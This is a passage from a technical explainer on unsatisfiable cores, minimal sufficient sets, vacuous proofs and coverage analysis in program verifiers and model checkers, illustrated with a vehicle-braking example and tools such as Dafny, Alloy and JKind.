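The table shows the algorithm run on the braking example, first from P1 to P6 and then in reverse. For each premise the algorithm keeps, the table gives the value that breaks the guarantee. The other values are v = 8, t = 1, a = 5 and a range of 30 m.

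| Step | P1 to P6 | P6 to P1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P1: still proved, delete | P6: still proved, delete |
| 2 | P2: fails at t = 3, keep | P5: still proved, delete |
| 3 | P3: fails at a = 1, keep | P4: fails at range 14, keep |
| 4 | P4: fails at range 14, keep | P3: fails at a = 1, keep |
| 5 | P5: fails at v = 14, keep | P2: fails at t = 3, keep |
| 6 | P6: still proved, delete | P1: fails at v = 14, keep |
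| Result | {P2, P3, P4, P5} | {P1, P2, P3, P4} |

The first run keeps P5 only because P1 has already gone, so a "keep" does not mean that a premise is MUST.

One pass through the list is enough, because by monotonicity a premise that was needed when K was larger is still needed when K is smaller. When the solver shows that a premise is needed, it also gives a countermodel, which anybody can check by arithmetic without trusting the solver. Solvers sometimes fail to reach an answer, though, especially on formulas that multiply variables together, as this one does. In that case it is safe to keep the premise. The result is still sufficient, but it may not be minimal.

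### QuickXplain

The deletion algorithm makes one solver call per premise, even if only a few premises matter. Junker (2004), in *QUICKXPLAIN*, introduced a divide-and-conquer method that works with many kinds of solver:

1. Split the list into a first half and a second half.
2. With the whole first half in force, find which premises in the second half are needed.
3. With only those premises in force, find which premises in the first half are needed.
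4. Return the premises from both steps.

Steps 2 and 3 apply the same procedure to each half, down to single premises. If the premises already in force are sufficient, the method discards the whole half after one call.

In the braking example, the first call shows that P1, P2 and P3 are insufficient, so at least one of P4, P5 and P6 is needed. The second call shows that P1 to P4 are sufficient, which eliminates P5 and P6 together and leaves P4. Five more calls show that P1, P2 and P3 are all needed. The total is seven calls, one more than deletion, because most of the premises are needed.

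QuickXplain makes fewer solver calls than deletion when the list is long and few premises are needed. Suppose there are 1,000 premises and the final set has four. QuickXplain splits a piece only if it contains one of those four, so it splits at most four pieces per round, with at most two calls per split. Reaching single premises takes ten rounds of halving, so the total is at most 2·4·10 = 80 calls, compared with 1,000 for deletion.

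Junker designed the method to find explanations that contain the constraints a user considers most important. Premises early in the list have priority, so the result contains P1 if P1 comes before P5, and P5 if the two are swapped. An engineer who has better evidence for one speed limit than for the other can put that limit first. With the deletion algorithm, the least trusted premises should go first instead.

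### Cores in Alloy specifications

Torlak and colleagues built core extraction into the Alloy Analyzer. Alloy is a language for describing software designs as logical constraints. The Analyzer translates these constraints into a Boolean formula and uses a solver to look for countermodels within a scope, a limit on how many objects of each kind may exist.

The Analyzer already highlighted the constraints behind the solver's own core. Torlak and colleagues replaced this with a loop that starts from that core and tries deleting one constraint at a time. Whenever the solver can still prove the claim, the loop continues with the new core, which is often much smaller. The loop also reuses clauses that the solver derived earlier, as long as they do not depend on the deleted constraint.

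The new method was tested on 21 problems with between 4 and 59 constraints. The unminimised cores were on average 2.4 times as large as the minimal ones. They contained at least half of the constraints in 20 of the 21 problems, while the minimal cores did so in only seven. One medical problem had 41 constraints, an initial core of 24 and a minimal core of 7. Plain deletion had not finished after an hour on this problem, while the new method took about three minutes. The new method was about ten times as fast as plain deletion on average, and 29 times as fast on the hardest problems. The specifications were small and the hardware dated from 2008, so the ratios are more informative than the absolute times.

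A minimal core can reveal mistakes in a specification that passes its checks. One of the three researchers had written an Alloy model of refutations, the derivations described above that end in an empty clause. The claim to be checked was that no set of clauses can have both a satisfying assignment and a refutation. The Analyzer found no countermodel, but the core did not include the definition of a satisfying assignment, even though the claim is partly about satisfying assignments.

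The model's definition of a refutation was so strict that no refutation could exist. Every refutation had to contain at least one step, and the rule for steps also applied to combining a clause with itself. A clause can be combined with itself only if it contains both a variable and its negation, and another line of the model ruled out such clauses.

A second check passed because the claim was too weak. It was meant to test the whole definition of a satisfying assignment, but the core contained only one line of that definition. The check would still have passed if someone had forgotten the keyword that gives each variable at most one value. To notice a suspicious gap in the core, the reader has to know which definitions should matter.

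The size of the core can also indicate that the scope is too small. One false claim passed at scope 2 with a core of only one definition. As Torlak and colleagues raised the scope, the core grew, until a countermodel appeared at scope 5. For a true claim, the core eventually stops growing.

### Finding every minimal set

Running the deletion algorithm in many orders may turn up both minimal sets for the braking example, but it cannot show that there is no third. MARCO, the algorithm that Liffiton and colleagues present, does show this. It maintains a second formula, the map, with one Boolean variable per premise. Each solution of the map picks out a subset of the premises whose status is still unknown. The algorithm repeats these steps:

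1. Take a solution of the map as the next subset to test, called the seed.
2. Use the solver to check whether the seed is sufficient.
3. If it is, shrink it to a minimal sufficient set by any method, such as deletion, and exclude every superset of the result from the map.
4. If it is not, add premises for as long as the seed stays insufficient. The premises left out at the end form a minimal cut set. Exclude every subset of the enlarged seed from the map.
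5. Stop when the map has no solutions left.

On the braking example, with seeds as large as the map allows, MARCO finishes in six rounds:

| Seed | Sufficient? | Result | Later seeds must |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 to P6 | yes | sufficient set {P1, P2, P3, P4} | omit one of these four |
| P2 to P6 | yes | sufficient set {P2, P3, P4, P5} | omit one of these four |
| P2, P3, P4, P6 | no | cut set {P1, P5} | include P1 or P5 |
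| all but P2 | no | cut set {P2} | include P2 |
| all but P3 | no | cut set {P3} | include P3 |
| all but P4 | no | cut set {P4} | include P4 |

The last four rows require P2, P3, P4 and at least one of P1 and P5, and the first two rows forbid exactly those combinations. The map therefore has no solutions, so the two lists are complete. This takes 17 solver calls if the search shrinks by deletion, compared with 64 to check every subset of the six premises. CPMpy, a Python library for constraint problems, includes a version of MARCO that works with Z3 and any other solver that supports switches.

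### Cut sets as hitting sets

The theorem that connects minimal sufficient sets and minimal cut sets also lets us compute either list from the other. In the solver literature's terms, each list consists of the minimal hitting sets of the other. A hitting set of a list shares at least one member with every set in that list.

This holds in the braking example. {P2}, {P3} and {P4} each hit both sufficient sets. P1 is only in the first and P5 only in the second, so the fourth cut set is the pair {P1, P5}. In the other direction, a set that hits all four cut sets must contain P2, P3 and P4, plus either P1 or P5. The minimal such sets are the two sufficient sets, {P1, P2, P3, P4} and {P2, P3, P4, P5}.

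CAMUS, an older algorithm that Liffiton and colleagues compare with MARCO, works in this second direction. It first finds every cut set with one premise, then every remaining one with two, and so on. It then computes the hitting sets without calling the solver again. But it cannot return any sufficient set until it has found every cut set, and there may be exponentially many.

Larraz and Tinelli, in *Finding Locally Smallest Cut Sets using Max-SMT*, show what a cut set can reveal about redundancy. They model an aircraft controller that must keep the aircraft below a certain altitude. The aircraft has three altimeters, and a triplex voter averages the two readings closest to each other. For each altimeter, one assumption limits the error in its reading. The designers would expect that at least two of these assumptions must fail before the aircraft climbs too high, but the analysis found a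 cut set with only one of them.

Suppose the error limit is 10 m and the true altitude is 1,000 m. The two working altimeters may read 1,010 m and 990 m. If the faulty one reads 971 m, the two readings closest to each other are 990 m and 971 m, which average 980.5 m. This is an error of 19.5 m, and the controller's safety margin allows for only 10 m. When Larraz and Tinelli doubled the margin's allowance for sensor error, the smallest cut set grew to two assumptions.

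Before the change, every sufficient set contained all three sensor assumptions, which made them MUST, so the third altimeter added nothing to the guarantee. After the change, any two of them are enough, so all three are MAY.

Proving that no smaller cut set exists means ruling one out for runs of every length. To save time, Larraz and Tinelli's method finds one countermodel and then looks for the smallest cut set among runs of the same length. In their initial experiments, the method was 5.6 times as fast on average, and its answers matched or came close to the true minimum. The method is good at finding a flaw like the one in the voter, but it cannot show that a design survives any single failure.

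### The cost of minimal sets

Because sufficiency is monotone, checking that a set is minimal takes one solver call to show that it is sufficient and one more per member to show that it is insufficient without that member. Marques-Silva, Mencía and Mencía (2024), in *The Sets of Power*, point out that deletion, QuickXplain and MARCO work with any monotone test in place of the solver.

But each call can take a lot of computation. For Boolean formulas, recognising a minimal unsatisfiable set requires showing that no assignment satisfies the whole set and finding a satisfying assignment for each smaller subset. Both kinds of problem are hard, and the combined task is DP-complete, which makes it at least as hard as either kind alone.

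The number of minimal sufficient sets can also be very large. No minimal sufficient set contains another, so by Sperner's theorem their number is at most the number of ways to choose half of the premises. That maximum is 20 for six premises and about 138 billion for forty. A guarantee that follows from any 20 of 40 premises, but no fewer, would reach it. Liffiton and colleagues report that many real benchmarks have exponentially many minimal sets.

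Engineers with long lists of premises will therefore often have only some of the minimal sets. They still know that every premise in those sets contributes to at least one proof, and they can check whether a premise is MUST with one solver call. But a premise that appears in none of those sets may be irrelevant or may belong to a set they haven't found.

### Scoring premises by voting power

Some researchers want to score each premise as well as classify it. Marques-Silva and colleagues adapt measures of voting power, which political scientists and economists devised to compare members of an assembly with unequal votes. The best known is the Shapley-Shubik index, from 1954. A premise's index is the probability that it is pivotal, meaning that it is the one that first makes the set sufficient when the premises are added one at a time in random order.

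In the braking example, P1 is pivotal only if P2, P3 and P4 come before it and P5 comes after it. That happens in 6 of the 120 possible orders of these five, so P1 scores 0.05, and by symmetry so does P5. P2, P3 and P4 split the remaining 0.9 equally, scoring 0.3 each, and P6 scores zero.

Calculating the index exactly is #P-hard, so it is thought to be harder than finding a single solution. Sampling random orders gives an estimate, but Martínez-Naredo, Mencía and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Shubik Attribution from Minimal Subsets*, note that an error below 0.001 with 95% confidence takes nearly a million orders, each of which needs several solver calls. They propose bounding the index without further calls, using the minimal sets that an algorithm such as MARCO has already found.

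Suppose we know only that {P1, P2, P3, P4} is sufficient and {P1, P3, P4, P5, P6} is not, and we draw the random order P6, P4, P1, P2, P5, P3. The first three premises are in the insufficient set, so the pivotal premise comes later. The known sufficient set is complete only when P3 arrives, so the pivotal premise is P2, P5 or P3. Over many orders, the share in which a premise is certain to be pivotal gives a lower bound on its index, and the share in which it is a candidate gives an upper bound. In Martínez-Naredo and colleagues' experiments, the bounds tightened as more subsets could be classified as sufficient or insufficient from the known sets.

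The index is of little use for MUST and irrelevant premises, because all MUST premises tie for the highest score and irrelevant ones score zero. It can separate MAY premises, though. In an example from Martínez-Naredo and colleagues, one clause belongs to every minimal set and scores 0.583. A second clause forms a minimal set with it and scores 0.25. Two others together form another minimal set with the first and score 0.083 each. A MAY premise tends to score higher when it needs fewer other premises.

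Different indices can rank the same premises differently. The Deegan-Packel index, which counts only minimal sets, gives P2 a score of 0.25 and P1 0.125, a ratio of two to one, while the Shapley-Shubik ratio is six to one. Marques-Silva and colleagues give an example in which the two indices rank two items in opposite orders, and they call it debatable which ranking is better. Neither index accounts for how likely a premise is to be false, so P3 and P4 score the same although a wet road could make only P3 false.

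The scores also depend on how many alternatives the engineers wrote down. If they add a third speed limit that can replace P1 or P5 on its own, P1's Shapley-Shubik score falls from 0.05 to about 0.017, even though the vehicle is the same.

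## Contradictory and unnecessary assumptions in program verifiers

A core does not show which assumptions matter if the assumptions contradict each other. If the braking list contains both P1 (speed at most 10 m/s) and P7 (speed at least 12 m/s), the solver may return {P1, P7} as the core. An engineer who reads this core as the list of what keeps the vehicle safe would conclude that the brakes do not matter.

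The core of a vacuous proof can be recognised, though, because the negated claim is missing from it. P1 and P7 contradict each other whatever the safety property is, so the solver doesn't need the negated claim. In the SMT-LIB version of the braking example, the negated claim had no switch, so nobody could have noticed that it was missing. If the negated claim has a switch and that switch is missing from the core, the proof is vacuous.

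### Vacuous passes in model checking

Hardware engineers ran into this problem before software engineers did. A model checker is a program that tests whether every run of a transition system satisfies a specification, such as "whenever an obstacle appears, the vehicle stops before reaching it". If no obstacle ever appears in the model, this specification holds even if the modeled vehicle has no brakes.

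In 1997 Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh called such a result a vacuous pass and gave an algorithm for detecting it. Drawing only on experience at IBM, where they worked, they reported that typically about 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment.

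The IBM algorithm handled only a restricted class of specifications. Kupferman and Vardi later defined vacuous passing more generally. A specification passes vacuously if it has some part that could be replaced by anything without making the specification fail. If that part occurs only once, trying the least favourable replacement is enough. In the example, that means replacing "the vehicle stops before reaching it" with "false". If "whenever an obstacle appears, false" still holds, then no obstacle ever appears.

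Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that, according to several studies, engineers do not regard every vacuity in a practical application as a problem. Some of the more general definitions of vacuity also take a lot of computation to check, so an engineer may wait a long time for a result of no interest.

Some recent tools check directly whether a property's trigger can be reached. *FCP* (2026), which presents a protocol for verifying artifacts that language models generate, describes using a model checker to search for a run that reaches the trigger while the assumptions hold. The model checker returns either such a run, which a person can inspect, or a proof that the trigger is unreachable, in which case the tool marks the property as vacuous.

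### Smoke testing

Program verifiers have long used a cruder test called smoke testing. The tool inserts `assert false` at some point in the program and tries to prove it. If the proof succeeds, no execution that satisfies the assumptions can reach that point, so either the assumptions contradict each other or the code there is dead. Boogie, Why3 and Frama-C all offer some version of this test.

Certora's tool, which checks smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), applies the test to the end of each rule that a user writes. Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks* gives a simple example, a rule that requires both x > 2 and x < 1, and a much less obvious one, a rule that deposits money, transfers it to a recipient and asserts that the recipient's balance is now positive. The second rule uses the same record of the caller's circumstances for both calls, which includes the amount of currency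 sent with the call. The deposit always fails if the amount is zero, and the transfer always fails if it isn't. No execution gets past both calls, so the assertion passes without being tested, although no two of the written requirements conflict.

Certora calls the check useful but not a good measure of coverage, meaning how much of the program the specification constrains. A rule passes the check if even one input reaches the end of the rule.

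### Labelling every assertion and assumption

In *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, Tomb and Joshi (2025) get the same information, and more, from the core of an ordinary proof. They built their analysis into Dafny and Boogie, the simpler language that Dafny translates programs into before verifying them. Boogie first rewrites the program as a series of assertions and assumptions. For example, the assignment x := x + 1 becomes the assumption that the new x equals the old x plus one.

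The verifier then works backwards through this series and builds one formula, the verification condition, which must be true for the program to be correct. Tomb and Joshi give each assertion or assumption a label L and a Boolean switch b_L. If Q is the condition for the rest of the program to succeed, the rules are:

```text
before "assert P":   (b_L and P) and Q
before "assume P":   (b_L implies P) implies Q
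```

The switch for an assumption works as it did in the braking example. Turning off the switch for an assertion makes the assertion impossible to satisfy. The solver receives the negation of the whole formula and, for each label, a named statement that its switch is on. The labels in the core correspond to the covered parts of the program.

With P1, P7 and the braking property as the only statements, the formula is:

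```text
(b1 implies v ≤ 10) implies
  ((b7 implies v ≥ 12) implies (bG and distance ≤ range))
```

The core is {b1, b7}. It does not contain bG, so the refutation still works if bG is false, which amounts to replacing the safety property with "false". One query therefore gives the same information as running a smoke test at every assertion whose label is missing from the core.

This also works when the contradictory assumptions have no labels. Those assumptions cannot appear in the core, but the goal's label will still be missing from the core if the solver used the contradiction.

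Tomb and Joshi call an element covered if some change to it could make verification fail. What it means for an element to be uncovered depends on its role:

| Uncovered element | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A goal, such as an assertion, a postcondition of the procedure under proof or a precondition of a procedure that it calls | The proof of this goal is vacuous |
| An `assume` statement or a precondition of the procedure under proof | The proof does not need this assumption |
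| A postcondition of a called procedure | This caller does not need it, but another might |
| An assignment or a call | The code is unreachable, or the specification does not constrain it |

An assertion is a goal at the point where it appears and an assumption for everything after it, so the verifier may prove it but never use it as an assumption. Boogie similarly splits each loop invariant (a condition that holds before and after every pass through the loop) into two goals and an assumption.

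### Two Dafny examples

The first example from Tomb and Joshi is a function, `Find`, that should return the position i of an element x in a sequence. It has a contract but no body, as often happens halfway through a project. The contract guarantees that i lies strictly between two given positions, `beg` and `end`, and that the element at i equals x. The calling code searches the sequence [42, 43] for 47 between positions 0 and 1. No whole number lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the contract is contradictory for this call. Dafny therefore proves the next line, which asserts that the element found is 45.

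By default Dafny accepts this silently. With the analysis on, it warns that it proved the assertion "using contradictory assumptions", and gives the same warning for its automatic check that i is a valid position. Dafny attaches the warning to the goals, so the programmer still has to find the faulty assumptions. The contract should allow i = `beg`, which would make position 0 available. But the element there is 42 and the contract guarantees 47, so `Find` should also require that x occurs in the range.

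The second example is a binary search, which looks for a key by repeatedly halving the part of the array where it could be. The precondition requires the array to be sorted, but Dafny only has to prove that the program never reads outside the array. The loop keeps its two indices in bounds whatever order the elements are in, so Dafny warns of an "unnecessary requires clause".

Deleting the sortedness clause would remove the warning, but the return statements are also uncovered, so the method could return anything and still verify. If the programmer adds the postcondition that a result of −1 means the key is absent, the sortedness assumption becomes MUST, because a search for 1 in [2, 3, 1] returns −1 without checking the last element. The unnecessary assumption was a sign that the specification did not constrain the result enough.

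Since version 4.4, Dafny has been able to warn about contradictory assumptions and about assumptions that no goal needed. A 2023 post by the Dafny team gives the flags, `--warn-contradictory-assumptions` and `--warn-redundant-assumptions`. These warnings depend on the proofs that the solver found, whereas the audit command lists unproved assumptions whether or not a proof used them.

The meaning of "redundant" varies between tools. Certora flags a requirement if the requirements before it imply it. In the braking list, it would flag the 10 m/s limit if that came after the 8 m/s limit, but not the mass limit, which rules out some vehicles. A check based on cores would flag the mass limit and whichever speed limit the solver happened not to use.

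### Overhead on four code bases

Tomb and Joshi ran the analysis on Dafny's standard library, a non-public project and two cryptographic libraries from Amazon Web Services. They compared ordinary verification with verification that also tracked coverage.

| Code base | Goals | Mean extra time | Median extra time | Failures without / with coverage | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Encryption SDK | 2,122 | 40% | 1% | 2 / 4 | 38 |
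| AWS Material Providers Library | 4,981 | 66% | 3% | 1 / 2 | 301 |
| Non-public project | 11,042 | 73% | −4% | 3 / 15 | 78 |
| Dafny standard library | 4,647 | 20% | 6% | 0 / 7 | 290 |

The means are much higher than the medians because a few very hard queries take most of the time. Without the slowest and fastest 1% of queries, the mean overhead falls to between 3% and 9%. The Dafny team had earlier estimated the overhead at about 30%. Tomb and Joshi suggest restructuring programs to avoid the extreme queries, which in their experience also makes proofs more stable.

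The proof failures that come with tracking coverage are a bigger obstacle than the extra time. An SMT proof is brittle if it stops working after a change that does not affect its meaning, such as renaming a variable. Tomb and Joshi tested for brittleness by verifying two of the code bases five times while randomly varying the order of declarations, the variable names and the solver's seed. With coverage on, failures rose from 18 to 85 in the non-public project and from 13 to 42 in the standard library. These numbers are small compared with the thousands of goals checked five times each, but a single failure can hold up a release. A team could reduce this problem by tracking coverage in a separate run, since the ordinary proof does not depend on it.

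The method could be compared with smoke testing only on the non-public project, because Boogie's smoke tests failed on many of the other benchmarks. On that project, smoke testing took about 11,000 seconds, compared with 8,400 for coverage, and required about 3.5 times as much solver work. Smoke testing produced 2,897 warnings, compared with 78 for coverage.

The second comparison is hard to interpret. Smoke-test warnings refer to the generated Boogie code, and there were too many for Tomb and Joshi to classify, so nobody knows how many pointed to real faults. Dafny's translation also puts some assertions where no execution can reach them, and the coverage tool automatically filters out several kinds of these. The figures show that a programmer could read through the 78 coverage warnings but could not reasonably read through the smoke-test warnings. The coverage warnings may still have missed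 some real contradictions.

### What the warnings were about

Of the 707 coverage warnings, 537 concerned redundant assumptions or assertions. The most serious finding was in the Material Providers Library, where 69 warnings came from an inconsistency in the background axioms that Dafny adds to every program. These axioms concerned whether an object in memory is newly created. They belong to the trusted base, so no programmer would have thought to check them. The Dafny developers have since corrected the axioms.

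Another 17 warnings came from `assume false`, which engineers had written to put off a difficult proof.

Another 31 warnings were about intentional proofs by contradiction, in which the programmer assumes the opposite of what they want to show and derives an impossibility. The assumptions in that part of the program are supposed to conflict, so Dafny lets the programmer mark the assertion to silence the warning. This is reasonable, but the mark would also silence a warning about an accidental contradiction, so reviewers have to read it too.

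### What the analysis can miss

Solvers do not normally minimise their cores, so a core may include the goal's label even when the assumptions already contradict each other. Dafny then gives no warning. Tomb and Joshi say they have not seen this cause trouble in practice, but they have not measured how close the cores are to minimal.

Minimising the core can still leave a contradiction undetected. With P1 to P7 all on the braking list, P1 to P4 and the negated claim still form a minimal core, as they did before P7 was added. If the solver returns that core, the goal is covered and the contradiction goes unnoticed. A smoke test at the same point would expose it, because the test replaces the goal with "false", which can be proved only from the contradiction. When a guarantee matters, it is therefore worth checking the assumptions directly as well.

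A warning that an assertion is unnecessary can also be misleading. SMT solvers cannot try every value in a "for all" statement, so the statement may carry a trigger, a pattern that some expression must match before the solver applies the statement to a particular value. Programmers sometimes add an assertion just to make a matching expression appear. The assertion may be uncovered because the proof does not logically need it, yet verification fails if the programmer deletes it. Some of the 201 redundant assertions in the standard library may be of this kind.

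The analysis is also coarse for functions. Dafny passes each function to the solver as one or more axioms containing most or all of its body, so the tool can detect whether a proof used the function but often not which parts of it.

### The same test on AI-written mathematics

*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) applies the idea to Lean theorems that AI agents wrote from a reference work on special functions. Once a proof is complete, the checker replaces the theorem's conclusion with an opaque statement that has no usable content and compiles the proof again. If the proof still compiles, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses contradict each other.

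The theorem that prompted the check is about the zeros of the Fresnel integral, a function of a complex number. The reference work lists the zeros with positive real and imaginary parts in order of absolute value. The Lean version assumed a list of the same zeros in order of increasing real part. No such list exists, because the real parts get arbitrarily close to 0 and none is the smallest. The hypotheses were therefore contradictory, but the proof still compiled. All the language-model judges that Mei and Douglas tested accepted the statement as a faithful translation, as did a model trained for the purpose, and only the vacuity check found the mistake.

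On three outside datasets, the vacuity checks raised 39 flags, of which 21 were false alarms. Thirteen of the false alarms came from two datasets that had no completed proofs, so the checker could only look for statements with trivial proofs, which many legitimate statements have. On the third dataset, 8 of 12 flags were false alarms, so a person still has to review what the checker finds.

A proof may also be empty because the program's specification doesn't say what the result should be. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle et al., 2026) reproduced a published method in which a language model writes programs in Dafny. On HumanEval, a set of simple programming tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 5.3% of those had a postcondition, which is a condition the result must satisfy. The rest had passed only checks such as termination.

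This happened because the example in the prompt had no postcondition, and Vempaty and colleagues blame the habit of reporting a single acceptance rate. A search for contradictory assumptions could miss the problem, because there may be none to find. The uncovered return statements would reveal it, as they did in the binary search.

### Checking that the assumptions can hold

The usual way to guard against contradictory assumptions is to prove that they can all be true at once. On a chat forum for Isabelle users, Weisberger asked how to do this, having several times proved propositions that turned out to be vacuous. One reply suggested replacing the conclusion with `False` and running Nitpick, which searches for counterexamples. Any counterexample is then a case in which all the assumptions hold. For the assumption x < 1, x = 0 is enough. Another message suggested having Sledgehammer, Isabelle's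 automatic proof search, try to prove `False` from the assumptions, which would show that they contradict each other. If neither tool succeeds, the assumptions may or may not be contradictory.

P1 to P6 all hold for a 1,500 kg vehicle travelling at 8 m/s with a reaction time of 1 s, a deceleration of 5 m/s² and a sensor range of 30 m, as anyone can check by hand. No case satisfies all of P1 to P7.

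Showing that a contract can be satisfied in one case may not be enough. The contract of `Find` is satisfiable, since its postcondition can be met when `beg` is 0, `end` is 2 and x is at position 1, but it is contradictory for adjacent positions. The programmer has to show that for every input the precondition allows, some result satisfies the postcondition. Writing a body for `Find` that Dafny accepts would show this.

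Systems that run continuously need a similar check at every step. *FCP* treats an assumption as legitimate only if it restricts the environment and not the system. It checks for blocking states, which are reachable states where every possible input would violate the assumption. Suppose P1 is an assumption about a controller that can accelerate the vehicle to 11 m/s. Once the vehicle reaches that speed, no input makes P1 true, so the proof ignores that run, even though an engineer would want to know about it.

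Assumptions from different authors can interfere as well. *FCP* compares several formal readings of the same requirement, and an earlier version pooled their assumptions. One reading's assumption masked a problem and caused that version's only false assurances. The current version checks each property under the assumptions of its own reading.

Assumptions can be consistent with each other and still be false of the real system. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), which describes AI agents that translate programs into a form a verifier can check, reports five incorrect verifications. Three of them were valid proofs about a more restricted program than the original. In one, the program reads groups of parentheses separated by spaces. The agents inferred a precondition that the text is not empty and has no leading, trailing or doubled spaces, but the program failed only on inputs that this precondition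 excludes. The precondition would pass a satisfiability check because many inputs, such as "()", satisfy it.

In the other two cases, the restriction was in a type. The original programs accept lists of any numbers, but the translated versions accept only lists of integers, and the faults appeared only with fractions. Neither program had a suspicious precondition.

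## Which parts of a model a safety proof needs

In Dafny, programmers usually write the loop invariants that a proof relies on. A model checker must find comparable facts itself to prove that a system that runs indefinitely, such as an aircraft controller, stays safe. Those facts also depend on parts of the model, so a core computed without considering them can leave out conditions that safety requires.

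A single solver query covers a fixed number of steps, but a run can have any number, so the query's core is not enough. If a solver shows that no run of up to 50 steps reaches an unsafe state, the core contains conditions that keep the system safe for 50 steps and perhaps no longer. Model checkers use induction to cover runs of every length.

### Induction and k-induction

A property P is inductive if two statements are true:

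1. P holds in every initial state.
2. Every allowed step from a state where P holds leads to another state where P holds.

Each statement mentions at most two states, so a solver can check it. Together they imply that P holds in every reachable state.

Consider a vehicle with a speed controller. Its state consists of a speed v, a target speed g and a mass m, which start at 0 m/s, 8 m/s and 1,500 kg. Three conditions define a step:

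- T1: the new speed equals the old target.
- T2: the target stays the same.
- T3: the mass stays the same.

The safety property P is that v is at most 10 m/s. It holds in every reachable state, because the speed is 0 at first and 8 from then on, but it is not inductive. A state with v = 5 and g = 50 satisfies P, but the next state has v = 50. The vehicle never reaches such a state, but statement 2 covers every state that satisfies P.

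One way to repair the proof is to add a lemma, an extra property that the checker proves together with P. The lemma L, "g is at most 10", is enough here. If P and L hold now, T1 keeps the next speed at 10 or below and T2 does the same for the next target, so P and L together are inductive. Property-directed reachability (PDR) searches for such lemmas automatically.

Another way is k-induction, in which the checker shows that P holds in the first k states of every run, and that whenever P holds in k consecutive states it also holds in the next one. Ordinary induction is the case k = 1. For the vehicle, k = 2 works without a lemma. If v is at most 10 in two consecutive states, the target in the first state was at most 10, because it became the speed in the second. The target has not changed since, so the third speed is also at most 10.

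Tools often combine the two methods, and a typical result is that P, together with a list of lemmas, is k-inductive for some k.

### Tracing a core through the lemmas

Suppose a tool takes the core from the query that proves P for the next state. The solver uses L and T1, so T1 is the only model condition in the core. The core omits T2, which the proof needs only because L depends on it. But T1 alone is not enough to guarantee P, because without T2 the target can jump to 50 and the speed follows it.

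Including too many lemmas causes the opposite error. PDR might also have found the lemma M, "m is at most 2,000", which depends on T3. A tool that collected the conditions behind every lemma would add T3 to the core, although mass has nothing to do with speed in this model.

Ghassabani and colleagues solved both problems with an algorithm that starts from a finished proof. It produces what they call an inductive validity core, a set of model conditions sufficient for a proof.

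1. Shorten k. Try k = 1, 2 and so on until the inductive step succeeds for P and all the lemmas together. Smaller values make every later query smaller.
2. Drop lemmas that P does not use. Prove the inductive step for P with all the lemmas available, and note which ones the solver's core contains. Do the same for those lemmas, then for any new ones they bring in, until nothing new appears.
3. Take the core. Give each condition of the model a switch, prove P and the remaining lemmas once more, and return the conditions whose switches the solver used.
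4. Optionally, minimise by deletion. Remove one condition at a time and run the whole model checker again. If it still proves P, leave the condition out.

For the vehicle, step 1 gives k = 1. Step 2 drops M, because P uses L and L uses only itself. Step 3 returns {T1, T2}. Step 4 keeps both conditions, because the speed can take any value without T1, and so can the target without T2.

Step 2 works outwards from P because two lemmas may depend on each other without helping to prove P. A tool that deleted one lemma at a time and checked whether the rest were still inductive would keep both.

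Recording which lemmas support which also helps people who build long proofs by hand. *Interactive Safety Verification of Distributed Protocols by Inductive Proof Decomposition* (2024) organises a proof as a graph with a node for each lemma and, under it, a node for each kind of step the protocol can take. Arrows show which lemmas are used to prove that a step preserves the lemma above it. If those lemmas are sufficient at every step node and every lemma holds initially, all the lemmas hold in every reachable state.

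### Why the first three steps can return too much

Steps 1 to 3 may give a core that is larger than necessary, for two reasons. First, if P uses lemma Q1 and Q1 uses lemma Q2, step 2 keeps both, even if Q2 would have been enough to prove P directly. Second, and more importantly, the algorithm considers only the lemmas in the starting proof, and a lemma that nobody has found might lead to a smaller core.

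Step 4 removes the excess, but it may never finish. Ghassabani and colleagues prove that checking whether a core is minimal is as hard as model checking itself, by turning any model-checking question into a question about minimality. Take any system T and a property P that is not true of every possible state. Add two new variables, x and y, with x false at the start, and write the new system as two conditions:

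- If x is true, y is true.
- If y is true, P is true, and the system moves as T allows.

The property to prove is "if x is true, P is true", which follows from the two conditions together. The first condition cannot prove it alone, because it does not mention P. The second can prove it alone exactly when T guarantees P, since nothing else connects x to P. The pair is therefore minimal exactly when T does not guarantee P. For models with unbounded numbers, no program can always decide whether T guarantees P, so no program can always recognise a minimal core.

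### Measurements on 476 models

Ghassabani and colleagues built the first three steps into JKind, a model checker for Lustre. In Lustre, each non-input variable has an equation that gives its value at every step, and each equation becomes one condition of the transition system. The property still holds if an engineer deletes an equation outside the core, which lets that equation's variable take any value.

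The researchers assembled 781 models, of which 476 were safe, 295 violated their property and 10 could not be settled. Most were small, with between 6 and 40 equations, but 81 came from the researchers' own avionics and medical projects and typically had over 300. The table compares the time for steps 1 to 3 with the time for the proof alone, using four SMT solvers.

| Solver | Mean time | Mean increase over the proof | Largest increase |
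|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 | 0.19 s | 17% | 84% |
| Yices | 0.59 s | 52% | 351% |
| SMTInterpol | 1.40 s | 47% | 176% |
| MathSAT | 3.07 s | 80% | 956% |

Adding step 4 increased the time by about 3,200% on average with either Z3 or Yices, and the analysis did not finish within an hour on nine of the larger models. Deletion from the full model, without the first three steps, ran out of time on 19 models.

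The quick cores were about 21% larger than the minimal ones on average, and in the worst case more than eight times the minimal size. The comparison leaves out the nine models on which minimisation timed out, so it is least informative about large models, where engineers would most like to skip step 4.

The experiment also compared cores with static slices. A slice contains every equation that the property's variables depend on, directly or indirectly. In one example, a filter combines its input with its previous output using some function f, takes the absolute value and adds it to a running total. The property is that the total is never negative. The slice includes f because the total depends on it, but the core leaves f out because an absolute value is non-negative whatever f returns. Across the experiment, slices were on average about five times as large as the quick cores.

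### Do different solvers find the same core?

Ghassabani and colleagues compared 13 cores for each model, one from each combination of four solvers and three proof settings, plus one from plain deletion. They measured the difference between two cores with the Jaccard distance, which is the share of their combined members that only one of them contains. The two minimal sets of the braking example, {P1, P2, P3, P4} and {P2, P3, P4, P5}, share three of their five combined members, so the distance is 0.4.

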